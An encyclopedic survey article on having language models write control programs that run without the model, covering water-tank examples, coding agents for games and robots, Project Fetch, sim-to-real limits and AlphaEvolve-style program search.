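# Using a language model to design autonomous systems that run without it

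## What it means to design with a model and run without it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Much of that text is program code, so the model can also write programs. There are two ways to use such a model to make a machine or a piece of software act on its own. People can connect the model to the system and let it choose each action while the system runs. Or they can have the model write a program that chooses the actions, then check the program and install it without the model. Both kinds of system are autonomous in the modest sense that they act without a person approving each action, such as moving a robot arm, restarting a server or routing an invoice.

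Writing the program in advance splits a system's life into two periods. Design time is when people and their tools specify, build and check a version of the system before releasing it. Run time is when the released version operates and acts on live inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a survey of software that adjusts itself while it runs, point out that designers work mostly from historical data and expert knowledge, and have time to debate a model's proposals. A running system has fresh measurements of its own situation, but it often has to decide before anyone could discuss the choice. A model that helps with drafting at design time therefore has to act more independently if it is also used at run time.

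The artefact is whatever the language model produces for use at run time: code, rules, settings or a small trained network. Its core is usually a controller, also called a policy, which turns the system's observations into its next action. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function π: O → A, where O is the set of possible observations and A is the set of possible actions. For simulated walking robots, it adds the time step as a second input so that the program can keep a rhythm.

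An evaluator is the simulator, test set or scoring program that rates candidate artefacts at design time. When Ahmed and colleagues had a model write a controller for the video game Pong, the evaluator was the game. One version of the controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model used this record to rewrite the controller so that it aimed for where the ball would be five ticks later. The rewritten controller scored +18 in the next game.

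### A water tank, controlled twice

One example is a water tank, one metre deep, with a valve on its inlet pipe. People draw water from it at unpredictable times. The only observation is the water level in centimetres, which a sensor reports. Once a second, something has to choose one of two actions, opening the valve or closing it.

A system has a model in the loop if it calls the language model during operation to choose or shape its actions. For example, a small program that controls a tank's valve might send the model a message like this every second: "The level is 47 cm. Keep the tank about half full. Answer 'open' or 'close'." The program then moves the valve according to the answer. That makes 86,400 calls a day, each of which takes time and money.

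With a model at design time only, an engineer describes the tank once, and the model writes a rule:

*Open the valve when the level is below 50 cm, otherwise close it.*

The engineer tests the rule on a simulated tank, finds that it keeps the water at the right level, and loads it onto a cheap chip beside the valve. The simulated tank is the evaluator and the rule is the artefact. In a system this small, the rule is also the whole controller. It is a frozen program because it doesn't change until someone issues a new version.

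### From a model in the loop to no model at all

Many real systems fall somewhere between these two tanks. One test sorts them: would the system still act if someone switched the model off?

| Arrangement | In the water tank | With the model switched off |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every action | The model answers "open" or "close" each second | The valve gets no further commands |
| The model writes fresh code for each instruction | An operator types "fill to 80 cm tonight" and the model writes a loop that does it | The current loop may finish, but no new instruction takes effect |
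| Fixed code calls the model for one bounded subtask | The 50 cm rule works the valve, and the model turns technicians' free-text notes into a yes/no field, "valve under repair" | The valve still follows the level, but the notes go unread |
| The model returns only to repair the program | The rule runs until a blank sensor reading crashes it, and the model then rewrites it | The valve works until the first fault that needs a rewrite |
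| The model is absent | The 50 cm rule runs alone | Nothing changes |

ReAct, a well-known way of prompting a language model to act step by step, belongs in the top row. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with their game-playing programs and unintentionally applied the switch-off test. They had limited their own method to 20 model calls, but ReAct needs one call per action, so any such limit would have stopped it from playing. They had to limit how much text it used instead.

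*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is a clear starting point in robotics for writing fresh code for each instruction. It prompted a code-writing model with import lines that showed which functions the robot offered, and with examples of instructions paired with code. The model then received each new instruction as a comment and wrote the Python below it. The system checked the code for import statements, special variables and two risky built-in functions, then ran it straight away. All of the design therefore happens between the command and the robot's movement, so an engineer has no chance to test the code first.

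Some of the generated programs ran without the language model, while others called it again as they ran. When told to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that looked up both positions and repeated the move until the block was no longer to the left of the bowl. Each pass through the loop used the robot's perception software but not the language model. Other loops contained a function called parse_obj, which turns a phrase such as "the left most block" into the name of an object by prompting the model for more code and running it. Applying the switch-off test to a program therefore requires tracing all of its function calls. Later robot work has kept the idea of model-written programs and added structure around it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists, among others, Code-BT, which compiles generated programs into behaviour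 trees (a branching format for robot control), and GenSwarm, which extends program-writing to groups of robots.

Business software has moved towards fixed code that calls the model only at set points. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have the model write a workflow's logic once, after which static code handles branching, tool choice, errors and retries. The code may still call the model to interpret messy text, such as a clinical note, but it fixes in advance when the call happens and what form the answer must take. They tested the approach on 400 function-calling tasks, where the artefact needed no model at run time, and on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of layouts, where one variant called the model to extract the fields. Both count as "compiled AI" under their definition, but only the function-calling workflow can run without the model. The invoice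 variant is also only partly predictable, because the model's output can vary even in bounded calls, as Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge.

Fixed code can also give the model much more freedom. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which an ordinary program drives the execution and calls the model at the steps that need reasoning. Within such a step, the model may use any tool, and its judgement can trigger functions that contain further model calls. Reading the program therefore won't show how many calls a run will make, which makes the design much closer to the loop.

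Repair is harder to classify, because the system may run for months without the model and then depend on it to fix a failure. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Wactorz*, describe an open-source system for homes, laboratories and factory floors in which a model writes small long-running programs, such as one that watches a webcam and another that turns on a lamp. When a program fails repeatedly, the system sends its code and the error report to the model and installs the rewritten code in place, so it is then running a version that no person released. In their demonstration, a user asked for a program that counts people and divides by zero on reaching ten. It failed three times in four seconds, the model repaired it, and the count went on to 11 and 12. The division served no purpose, but the user had asked for it, and the repaired program no longer did it. Kasnesis and colleagues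 write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent." They report one run of one scenario and no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but little about how often it does.

A more invasive kind of repair changes the live memory of a crashed program, rather than its code, so that the program can continue. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) tests this on 265 errors from 18 real software projects, with a guard that traces where the altered data goes. The guard flagged 17.4% of the runs that passed because altered data might reach an operation that the developers had protected. A valve program that resumed with an invented water level would raise the same concern on a smaller scale.

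The model does all of its work before release, because it is absent when the system runs. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that can read files, write and run code, and revise it from the results. The agent read the source code of a simulated environment, wrote a control program, tested and revised it, and kept the best candidate. The chosen program then ran in new situations "without further LLM inference or policy updates". Its owner may still return to the model later for a better version, but that begins a new design time, and someone has to decide to release the result. In Wactorz, by contrast, an error message is enough to bring the model back.

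### Readable rules and opaque networks

Switching off the language model does not remove machine learning from a system. In Wactorz the small satellite computers next to the sensors make no language-model calls at all, yet they can load a trained detector and run it on every reading. When Zhang and colleagues gave their coding agent only recorded data to work from, it was free to build decision trees or regression models into its program, both of which take their numbers from data. (Whether the law would call such a program an AI system is a separate matter.)

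Removing the language model also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the controller that remains. The Pong controller is easy to understand because its main line just adds five ticks' worth of the ball's speed to the ball's position. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a controller learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. That network also runs without a language model, and after 20 million steps of practice it played better than the written program, but people can't easily tell how it plays from its many numerical weights. Similarly, a small network could control the water tank as well as the 50 cm rule does, but an engineer who inspected its weights would not find the number 50 there.

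Some artefacts are readable in part. For the simulated walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues used controllers of this form:

action = clip(W · φ(o, t), a_min, a_max)

Here φ(o, t) is a list of quantities computed from the observation o and the time t, such as the speed of a joint or a sine wave timed to the gait. The language model chose these quantities and wrote the code that computes them. An automatic search set the weights in the table W by trying small random changes and keeping those that raised the score. The program rescales the quantities before weighting them, and "clip" keeps the result within the motors' allowed range. A reader can see which quantities the controller uses and every weight, but the only reason for a weight's value is that the controller scored well with it.

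Even fully readable code helps only if somebody reads it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a growing habit among developers of accepting generated code with little or no review. A frozen program is at least easier to inspect because it does not change.

### Older tools that work before the program runs

Tools that help build a program but aren't needed to run it are much older than language models. Compilers have turned formula-like notation into machine instructions since the 1950s, and the compiled program runs without the compiler. Some compilers come with a proof of correctness. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) defines a verified compiler as one that either reports an error or produces code that preserves the meaning of the source program. Program synthesis, which goes back to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, aims to generate a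 program that is certain to satisfy a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Control engineers also use tools that generate code from diagrams. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes one used for reactor protection. A generator turns the diagram into C code, a separately written checker compares every block and connection with the diagram, and a verified compiler compiles the C code. A language model that writes a controller but isn't needed to run it differs from these tools only in that it doesn't guarantee that its output matches the request.

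*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested how often a language model can produce a design that meets a formal specification. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got one attempt at each of 433 specifications for small state machines, all known to have a solution. With the better of two output formats, it returned 361 candidates within its limits. An automatic checker confirmed that 229 were correct. Of the rest, 51 had syntax errors, the checker ran out of time on 41, and 40 were well formed but broke the specification. Those 40 are the kind of wrong answer a hurried engineer would install. A dedicated synthesis tool solved 396 of the 433. Newer models would very likely score higher, but a higher score still would not guarantee that a particular design is correct.

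Those tests at least began with an exact specification. Most people who ask a model for a program begin with a sentence, which may be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping a single 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. "Keep the tank half full" is also ambiguous if the tank has sloping sides, because half the height is then not half the water. *Djinnlang* (2026) shows one way to restore the guarantee, with a programming language in which people write only specifications. The language requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous, and the model must supply both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, for now at a high cost. The proof covers only the step from specification to code, so someone who needed 60 cm but specified 50 gets a program proved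 correct for 50.

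## Writing the control program directly

The simplest way to design a system with a model and run it without one is to have a coding agent write the entire controller. The agent needs roughly what a human programmer would need: a description of the job, a place to run its code and enough attempts to correct its mistakes.

### From a task description to a frozen program

The agent first reads what the controller will receive and what it has to return. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent wrote programs for simulated games and robots, supplied one file listing the tasks and their targets and another giving the format of the observations and actions. Their prompt asked for a working function for each task and ruled out training a model or loading trained weights. The agent then worked alone, and could run a program, look at the score and the recorded play, and edit the code. When a new version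 looked better, the agent tried it for a few dozen episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task). If the improvement held, it ran that version unchanged for 100 episodes. It then submitted whichever version had done best over 100 episodes.

Ahmed and colleagues use a similar loop for their game controllers. Their model always revises its latest program, even when an earlier one scored higher. A separate record keeps the best program so far, so a bad revision uses up one attempt but can't make the final result worse.

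Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, document one such run. GPT-5.2 had to write a program that drives a simulated two-wheeled robot across a map to a goal, and an older model, GPT-4o, made the repairs. Automatic tests checked the code and then complete drives. To pass, the robot had to come within 20 pixels of the goal in 2,500 steps without a collision.

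The first program got the robot no closer than 102.5 pixels to the goal, and it used a software library that the tests banned. After GPT-4o edited the code, the robot did worse, starting 222.4 pixels from the goal and getting no nearer than 199.9. The method allows one such edit before it changes the instructions instead, so GPT-4o turned the failures into new rules for the prompt. These required the program to slow down and turn near obstacles, and to start a 40-step "unstick" manoeuvre if it had made no progress for 25 steps. GPT-5.2 then wrote a new program, which still contained the banned library. One more edit removed the library, and the finished program passed every test.

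Tripathi and colleagues ran this procedure five times with each of five models. On the first attempt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never passed the tests, and the three newer models passed in two or three of their five runs. With repairs, every run eventually passed, although GPT-4o needed up to 15 rounds.

A revision can also be tiny. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks is to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. In an early recording, the robot's torso moved ahead of its supporting foot and it fell. The agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, which made the robot switch legs sooner. In the next recording, it stayed upright for the full 1,600 steps.

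Agents also run code just to learn how the simulator behaves. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) found from logs that agents calibrated physical models and tested edge cases before settling on a strategy. In the 16 environments that had a hand-built planner, their three agent set-ups averaged 56% to 95% success, against 47% for the planners.

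### Programs written from a simulator's source code

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked whether an agent could skip most of the trial and error of reinforcement learning by reading the simulator's source code. This code, which they call a readable world model, specifies what each action does and what earns a reward. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting.

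The main test had 16 tasks in four families: squad battles in the game StarCraft II, coordination between simple moving particles, navigation through grids of rooms, and landing or walking under simulated physics. The agent worked on each family in three separate sessions, with at most 1,600 episodes per task, including failed attempts. The reinforcement learning methods trained for about 2 million steps in StarCraft and up to 10 million elsewhere. During evaluation, the finished programs received the same observations as the trained networks and did not call the language model.

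The table gives some of the results as averages over three runs. Its last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the agent could not see the source code.

| Task | Reinforcement learning (model-free) | Programs, with source code | Programs, without source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft "corridor", games won | 0% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6, games won | 6.3% | 100% | 93.0% |
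| StarCraft, 8 Marines against 9, games won | 94.8% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| DoorKey, success | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LunarLander without wind, score | 228.4 | 289.6 | 291.4 |
| BipedalWalker, score | 208.8 | 295.6 | 236.0 |

The programs beat the model-free methods, which don't predict the environment, in 15 of the 16 tasks, all but the battle of 8 Marines against 9. Zhang and colleagues also tested model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to improve. One of these beat the programs in the same Marine battle, in one coordination task and in both walking tasks.

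Producing the programs took far less practice. In DoorKey, a character has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earns a reward only at the end. The agent needed an average of 1,789 steps to produce a program that succeeded at least 80% of the time. DreamerV3, a model-based method, needed 400,000 steps, and the model-free method DQN never reached that success rate.

These counts include the 100 episodes used to confirm the result, which sometimes make up nearly the whole count. A coordination task called Spread took the agent 2,500 steps, exactly 100 episodes of 25 steps, so the first program it tested passed in all three sessions. The saving is much smaller where control is hard. BipedalWalker took the agent about 530,000 steps, compared with 633,000 for PPO. Step counts also leave out the agent's reading and reasoning between runs, and everything the model learned before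 the experiment began.

Reading the rules helps most when rewards are rare. Zhang and colleagues removed the small rewards for damage and kills in StarCraft, leaving only a reward for the outcome. QMIX, the model-free method for these battles, then won no games, because it never won by chance and so had no wins to learn from. The coding agent could read what counted as winning, and its programs still won every game in three of the four battles and 56% of games in the fourth, the Marine battle.

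### A retreat-and-attack rule, line by line

One of the published programs controls the battle in the table's second row. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight hand to hand, so a good tactic for a Stalker is to shoot, back away from approaching Zealots while its weapon recharges, and shoot again, which players call kiting. Each unit runs its own copy of the program and sees only its own surroundings.

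The program describes each visible enemy as a row of numbers, r. In this row, r[1] is the distance, r[2] and r[3] are the east–west and north–south offsets, and r[6] is 1 for a Zealot. The game divides distances by 9, so the program multiplies them by 9 again. The counter "tick" goes up by one with each decision. These are the lines that govern a Stalker:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `if size == 136:` | Checks from the length of the observation that this is the right battle |
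| `melee = [r for _, r in enemies if r[6] > .5]` | Lists the enemy Zealots in view |
| `danger = min((r[1]*9 for r in melee), default=9.)` | Finds the distance to the nearest one, or uses 9 if there is none |
| `kite = danger < 2.8 or (tick-last_shot < 4 and danger < 5.7)` | Chooses retreat if a Zealot is within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units when the last recorded shot was fewer than four decisions ago |
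| `if kite: vx = vy = 0.` | Begins working out an escape direction |
| `for _, r in enemies:` | Goes through every visible enemy, including Stalkers |
| `w = 1./max(.1, r[1]*9)**2` | Gives nearer enemies more weight |
| `vx -= r[2]*9*w` | Steers away from this enemy, east or west |
| `vy -= r[3]*9*w` | Steers away from it, north or south |
| `return move(vx, vy - (.35 if tick < 25 else 0), True)` | Moves one step away, with an extra pull south during the first 24 decisions |
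| `target = min(targets, key=target_score)[0]` | If there is no need to retreat, picks a target in range |
| `if stalker and tick-last_shot >= 4: last_shot = tick` | Restarts the timer if at least four decisions have passed |
| `return 6+target` | Attacks, since action numbers from 6 upwards mean "attack this enemy" |

Suppose a Zealot stays 4 units away. Just after a shot, the Stalker retreats because the Zealot is within the 5.7-unit limit. Four decisions after the shot, only the 2.8-unit limit applies, so the Stalker fires again. The steering is just as easy to follow. Each enemy pushes the Stalker away with a strength of one divided by its distance, so a Zealot 2 units to the east pushes it west by 0.5, and an enemy 4 units to the north pushes it south by 0.25. The move function then picks one of four compass directions, penalizing any that would leave the Stalker close to an enemy.

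The allied Zealots have an even simpler rule. Each one attacks the enemy Stalker with the lowest total of distance, health and shields. Because they all use the same rule, they tend to attack the same enemy without communicating. In this battle the programs lost 39% of their units, while QMIX lost 99.8%.

A reader can check all of this and change any number in it, but can't tell from the code why the limits are 2.8 and 5.7, or why the Stalkers should drift south at the start, which presumably suits this particular map. The program is also highly specialised, as its first line shows. The interface didn't provide the name of the battle, so the agent wrote one file for all four battles, which it distinguishes by the length of the observation. Relying on such details is one reason this kind of program can fail when conditions change after release.

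### How much the source code helped

Without the source code, the agent still had the task descriptions and interface documentation, and it could still run its programs. With the code, its average was better in eight of the 16 tasks, worse in three, and 100% either way in the other five. The largest gap was in BipedalWalker, where results without the code also varied much more between sessions. With only three sessions each with and without the code, the smaller differences probably mean little.

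Even when GPT-6 Astra wasn't given the source code, its programs beat model-free reinforcement learning in the same 15 tasks. So most of their advantage must have come from something else, such as the model's general knowledge of games and physics, or the cycle of running and revising. All 16 tasks belong to public benchmarks that researchers have discussed for years. The model may well have seen their rules, or even their code, in training, so withholding the source code may not have kept the model from knowing it.

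Access to the environment's source code did help in specific ways. FourRooms is a grid of four rooms in which the character sees only the cells nearby. The source code shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so once the program has found the opening, it can assume the rest of that wall is solid. Programs written with and without the code always reached the goal, but those written with it took 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for the others. The benefit was larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to work from recordings of a robot arm. The code defined when each object counted as correctly placed, so the agent could sort the recordings by what the arm had achieved. On the set with few complete demonstrations, the agent's programs scored 96.2 with the code and 40.9 without it.

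### Programs fitted to recorded data

The kitchen task belongs to a different part of the study, in which the agent could read the source code and a fixed set of recordings but had to submit a program without running anything in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues used recordings from D4RL, a standard collection, and compared the results mostly with published scores for other methods. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a reference expert.

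| Recordings of | Coding agent, average | Best other method, average |
|---|---|---|
| A ball steered through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| A four-legged robot in mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| A robot arm in a kitchen | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Simulated animals and walkers (locomotion) | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| A robot hand using a pen, hammer and door (dexterous manipulation) | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The maze programs were still mostly readable rules. For one of them, the agent estimated from the recordings that braking from high speed took about 20 steps, so it wrote a controller that slows down well before each turn.

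The locomotion programs were often fitted statistical models. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, one program used kernel ridge regression, which predicts the right action from recorded actions in similar situations. It learned from only ten recorded runs and scored 41.0, about the same as those runs. The code of such a program is readable, but its behaviour depends on the stored examples, so reading the code explains little about why the robot moves as it does.

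Two attempts at Hopper, a one-legged robot, show how much the score depends on the agent's choices. Both fitted a regression to examples from the same recordings. One used examples from long stretches of good movement and scored 45.8. The other mixed random examples with moments after which the robot did well for a short while, and scored 12.5.

A program for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, did worse still. The agent chose it because it copied recorded actions more accurately in promising situations, with an error of 0.073 instead of 0.086. The program scored 3.7, and in at least 67 of its 100 test episodes the robot finished behind its starting point. Accurate copying doesn't guarantee good walking, because small errors can carry the robot into positions that aren't in the recordings. A single trial run would have exposed the problem, but the rules of this test didn't allow one.

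The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same handicap, but it is better evidence about writing a controller without feedback than with it. With feedback, the agent produced a good walker in BipedalWalker, though it needed half a million steps and DreamerV3 did better.

Later results suggest that the poor score for dexterous manipulation isn't a fixed limit either. *PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-6 Astra to write frozen programs for robot hands, but let the model practise extensively in simulation. It also gave the model ready-made functions such as "grasp an object of this size", so that it didn't have to control every joint separately. Across 26 simulated two-handed tasks, the programs succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the best trained network.

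Much of that came from repairing one stage of a task at a time. If a task has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 33% of the time. The agent therefore measured each stage separately and worked on the least reliable one, which raised overall success from 44.6% to 60.6%. Trained networks still did better on 11 of the 26 tasks, including pouring from hand to hand and handling a frying pan. Ruan and colleagues conclude that coding agents "write motion well and sustained contact poorly".

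### Project Fetch: programming a robot dog

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried something similar with a physical four-legged robot that anyone can buy. In a one-day experiment in August 2025, described in *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave one team access to Claude. Each team had to get its robot dog to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program to steer the robot, and finally tried to write a program that would find and fetch the ball by itself.

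The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and laser sensor. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Once it had a connection, though, it wrote the steering program faster than the team with Claude. Only the team with Claude got close to the final goal. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

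Two mishaps that day were not caused by bad code. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. The same team trained its ball detector on green balls, and the robot then had trouble finding one on green grass. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that code "carries out a wrong goal or assumption as faithfully as a right one".

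In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. Over three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, while the team with Claude had written 10,309 and the team without it 1,136. One team of novices in each condition is a weak baseline, but better volunteers seem unlikely to have closed such a large gap.

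Opus 4.7 still couldn't retrieve the ball. It got the robot into position behind the ball, but then pushed the ball with too little control. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. None of the tasks required low-level control, such as working out how to drive the robot's motors.

In these experiments, Claude wrote several ordinary programs that, as far as either account shows, didn't need it afterwards. They read the sensors, tracked the robot's path, detected the ball and let a person steer from a laptop. The steering program wasn't autonomous, since a person chose every move. The team's 2025 attempt at autonomous fetching was also a program. Ilie and colleagues don't state whether, in 2026, a finished program tried to fetch the ball or Claude sent commands during the attempts. Project Fetch is therefore weak evidence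 about fixed controllers that run without the model, though it is good evidence that a model can quickly get unfamiliar hardware working.

### What simulated results leave unproved

In a game like StarCraft, the code sets the rules of the world, so a weapon given a range of 6 units has a range of exactly 6 units. A simulator of a physical robot is only an approximation, and Zhang and colleagues accept that any mismatch could make their programs less reliable. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents tend to treat the simulator as a complete and correct description of the job. They may then rely on details that a real robot lacks, or miss ones that it has, such as delays, changing friction and sensors that drift out of calibration.

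The water tank's 50 cm rule could run into this problem. It works well in a simulator where the water's surface is perfectly flat. Real water ripples as it flows in, so the sensor reading might jump between 49 and 51 cm, and the valve would then open and close every second or so until it wore out. The fix is easy (open the valve below 48 cm and close it above 52), but the simulated test wouldn't show that the rule needed it.

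Sometimes a program depends on the simulator itself. Tripathi and colleagues also tested their method in a 3D simulator with a small wheeled robot, and describe the result as ready to deploy. But they prompted the model to use the simulator's supervisor functions, which report the robot's true position. A real robot would need another way to find its location.

Simulators also make practice easier. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of simulated robot tasks using only the robot's sensors. It solved 53% when it could also return to saved moments and retry the hard part, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

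According to Li and colleagues' survey of robot programming, researchers rarely measure how well such programs transfer to real machines, but the survey includes a few cases. One system, ReSkill, rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation and developed a program for each. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 on the real robot.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs for two real robot arms, including one for plugging in a charger. The charger program that the agent developed entirely in simulation never succeeded on the real arms, because it failed to grasp the plug. When the agent instead worked on the real arms and used simulation only to check ideas, its frozen program succeeded every time. Each approach had only one development run, so another simulation-only attempt might have gone better. Across eight tasks, the frozen programs that the agent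 developed on the real arms succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, with no person or agent involved.

Ruan and colleagues repeatedly ran each frozen program on a real robot, corrected the simulator wherever the robot behaved differently, and had the agent revise the program in the corrected simulator. The program that played "Ode to Joy" on the piano succeeded in all 32 simulated layouts before one correction and in none after it. The next revision succeeded in 31. They also showed frozen programs stacking cubes, playing the piano and writing with a brush on the real robot, but they measured reliability only in simulation.

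Tests on recorded data can be misleading in the same way. In a robotic endoscopy study that Li and colleagues describe, a controller seemed to work in tests on recordings but then failed all 16 physical insertions, triggering an emergency stop each time. A coding agent then revised the controller using physical results that people had labelled. Over four versions, successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 out of 21.

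## Searching through many candidate programs

The coding agents described so far mostly worked on one program at a time, revising it until it was good enough. Another method keeps a pool of programs and has the model write hundreds or thousands of variations on the best ones. This kind of evolutionary search is much older than language models. Earlier versions changed the code at random, which usually stopped it from running. A model trained on code makes changes that are much more likely to run and often make sense, so the search wastes fewer attempts.

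### The search loop

In outline, the search works like this:

```
pool = [a simple starter program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = two good programs from the pool
    child   = the model's attempt to improve on the parents
    score   = the evaluator's score for the child
    if the child runs and scores well, add it to the pool
return the program with the highest score
```

For the water tank, one parent might open the valve below 48 cm and close it above 52 cm. Another might switch at 50 cm but open the valve early if the level has dropped quickly in the past minute. A model given both programs in its prompt could write a child that combines the two ideas. The evaluator runs the child on the simulated tank, and the child joins the pool if it scores well. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so all the progress is in the pool of programs.

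A search that keeps only the best program can easily get stuck, because every child is a small change to the same idea. Many systems therefore split the pool of programs into "islands" that evolve separately. From time to time, the search empties the weakest islands and restarts them with the best programs from the others.

### A pendulum and a ball in a cup

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, applied this method to two simulated control problems. In one of them, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The motor has only a sixth of the torque needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal, so it has to rock the pendulum back and forth to build up speed. At each time step, the controller earns

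reward = 1 − |θ|/π − 0.1·|u|, plus 1 more if |θ| is at most 0.5

where θ is the angle from upright in radians and u is the torque, between −1 and 1. Hanging still earns 0 per step, and balancing upright without using the motor earns 2.

Each prompt contained two good programs from earlier rounds and the first line of a new one, labelled as an improved version. StarCoder2-Instruct, an open model with 15 billion parameters, wrote the rest. The search used ten islands and generated about 10,000 programs per run, which took around ten hours on a single graphics card. The best program from one run amounts to two rules:

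- If |x| < 0.5, torque = 5x − 0.9v
- Otherwise, torque = 1 in the direction of v

Here x is the angle the pendulum must still turn to be upright, and v is its speed of rotation. Far from the top, the motor always pushes at full strength in the direction the pendulum is already moving, like a parent pushing a child on a swing. Within about 29 degrees of upright, the motor pushes towards the top but eases off if the pendulum is approaching too fast. Engineers have standard methods for checking whether a rule this simple keeps the pendulum stable near the top.

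The other problem was to catch a ball on a string in a moving cup. The winning program was messier, and several of its conditions never took effect because they checked for positions outside the area the cup could move in. The evaluator didn't penalize useless code, so removing it wouldn't have improved the program's score. Bosio and Mueller then watched the program play and noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it, and in 10,000 trials from random starting positions the cup missed the ball much less often. Bosio and Mueller had also built the system, so their repair doesn't show how easily an outsider could have done the same.

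### From FunSearch to Google's data centres

Bosio and Mueller based their method on FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system that searched for programs to solve mathematical problems. According to Liu, Huang and colleagues in *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026), AlphaEvolve extended the approach in 2025 to a wider range of algorithms and engineering problems. It uses the same loop and, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), can evolve code in any programming language and returns only correct programs with top scores to the pool. To keep the pool varied, it can use islands or MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

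*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's users typically supply the evaluator. Supplying it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led the search to valid solutions. Many of these details became clear only after the experts saw what the search produced.

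The best-known result in everyday use is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule addresses what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". If a machine has no memory left but half its processors are idle, those processors can't be used until a job finishes, so it helps to place jobs in a way that uses up both at a similar rate. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been running in production for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, which is like adding 700 machines to a fleet of 100,000 identical ones.

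Google DeepMind also listed "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" as the practical advantages of having the rule as human-readable code. Such a rule is easy to deploy because it doesn't need a separate system to run a neural network each time a job arrives.

### Rules for one particular workload

A search that costs a few dollars makes it practical to write a separate rule for each workload. Caches are a natural place to try this. A cache is a small, fast store for copies of requested items, and when it is full it has to evict something to make room. FIFO, the simplest common rule, evicts whatever has been there longest, and LRU evicts whatever has gone unused longest. Which rule works best depends on the requests. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) replayed 106 recordings of real storage traffic with 17 known rules, and no rule was best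 on even half of the recordings.

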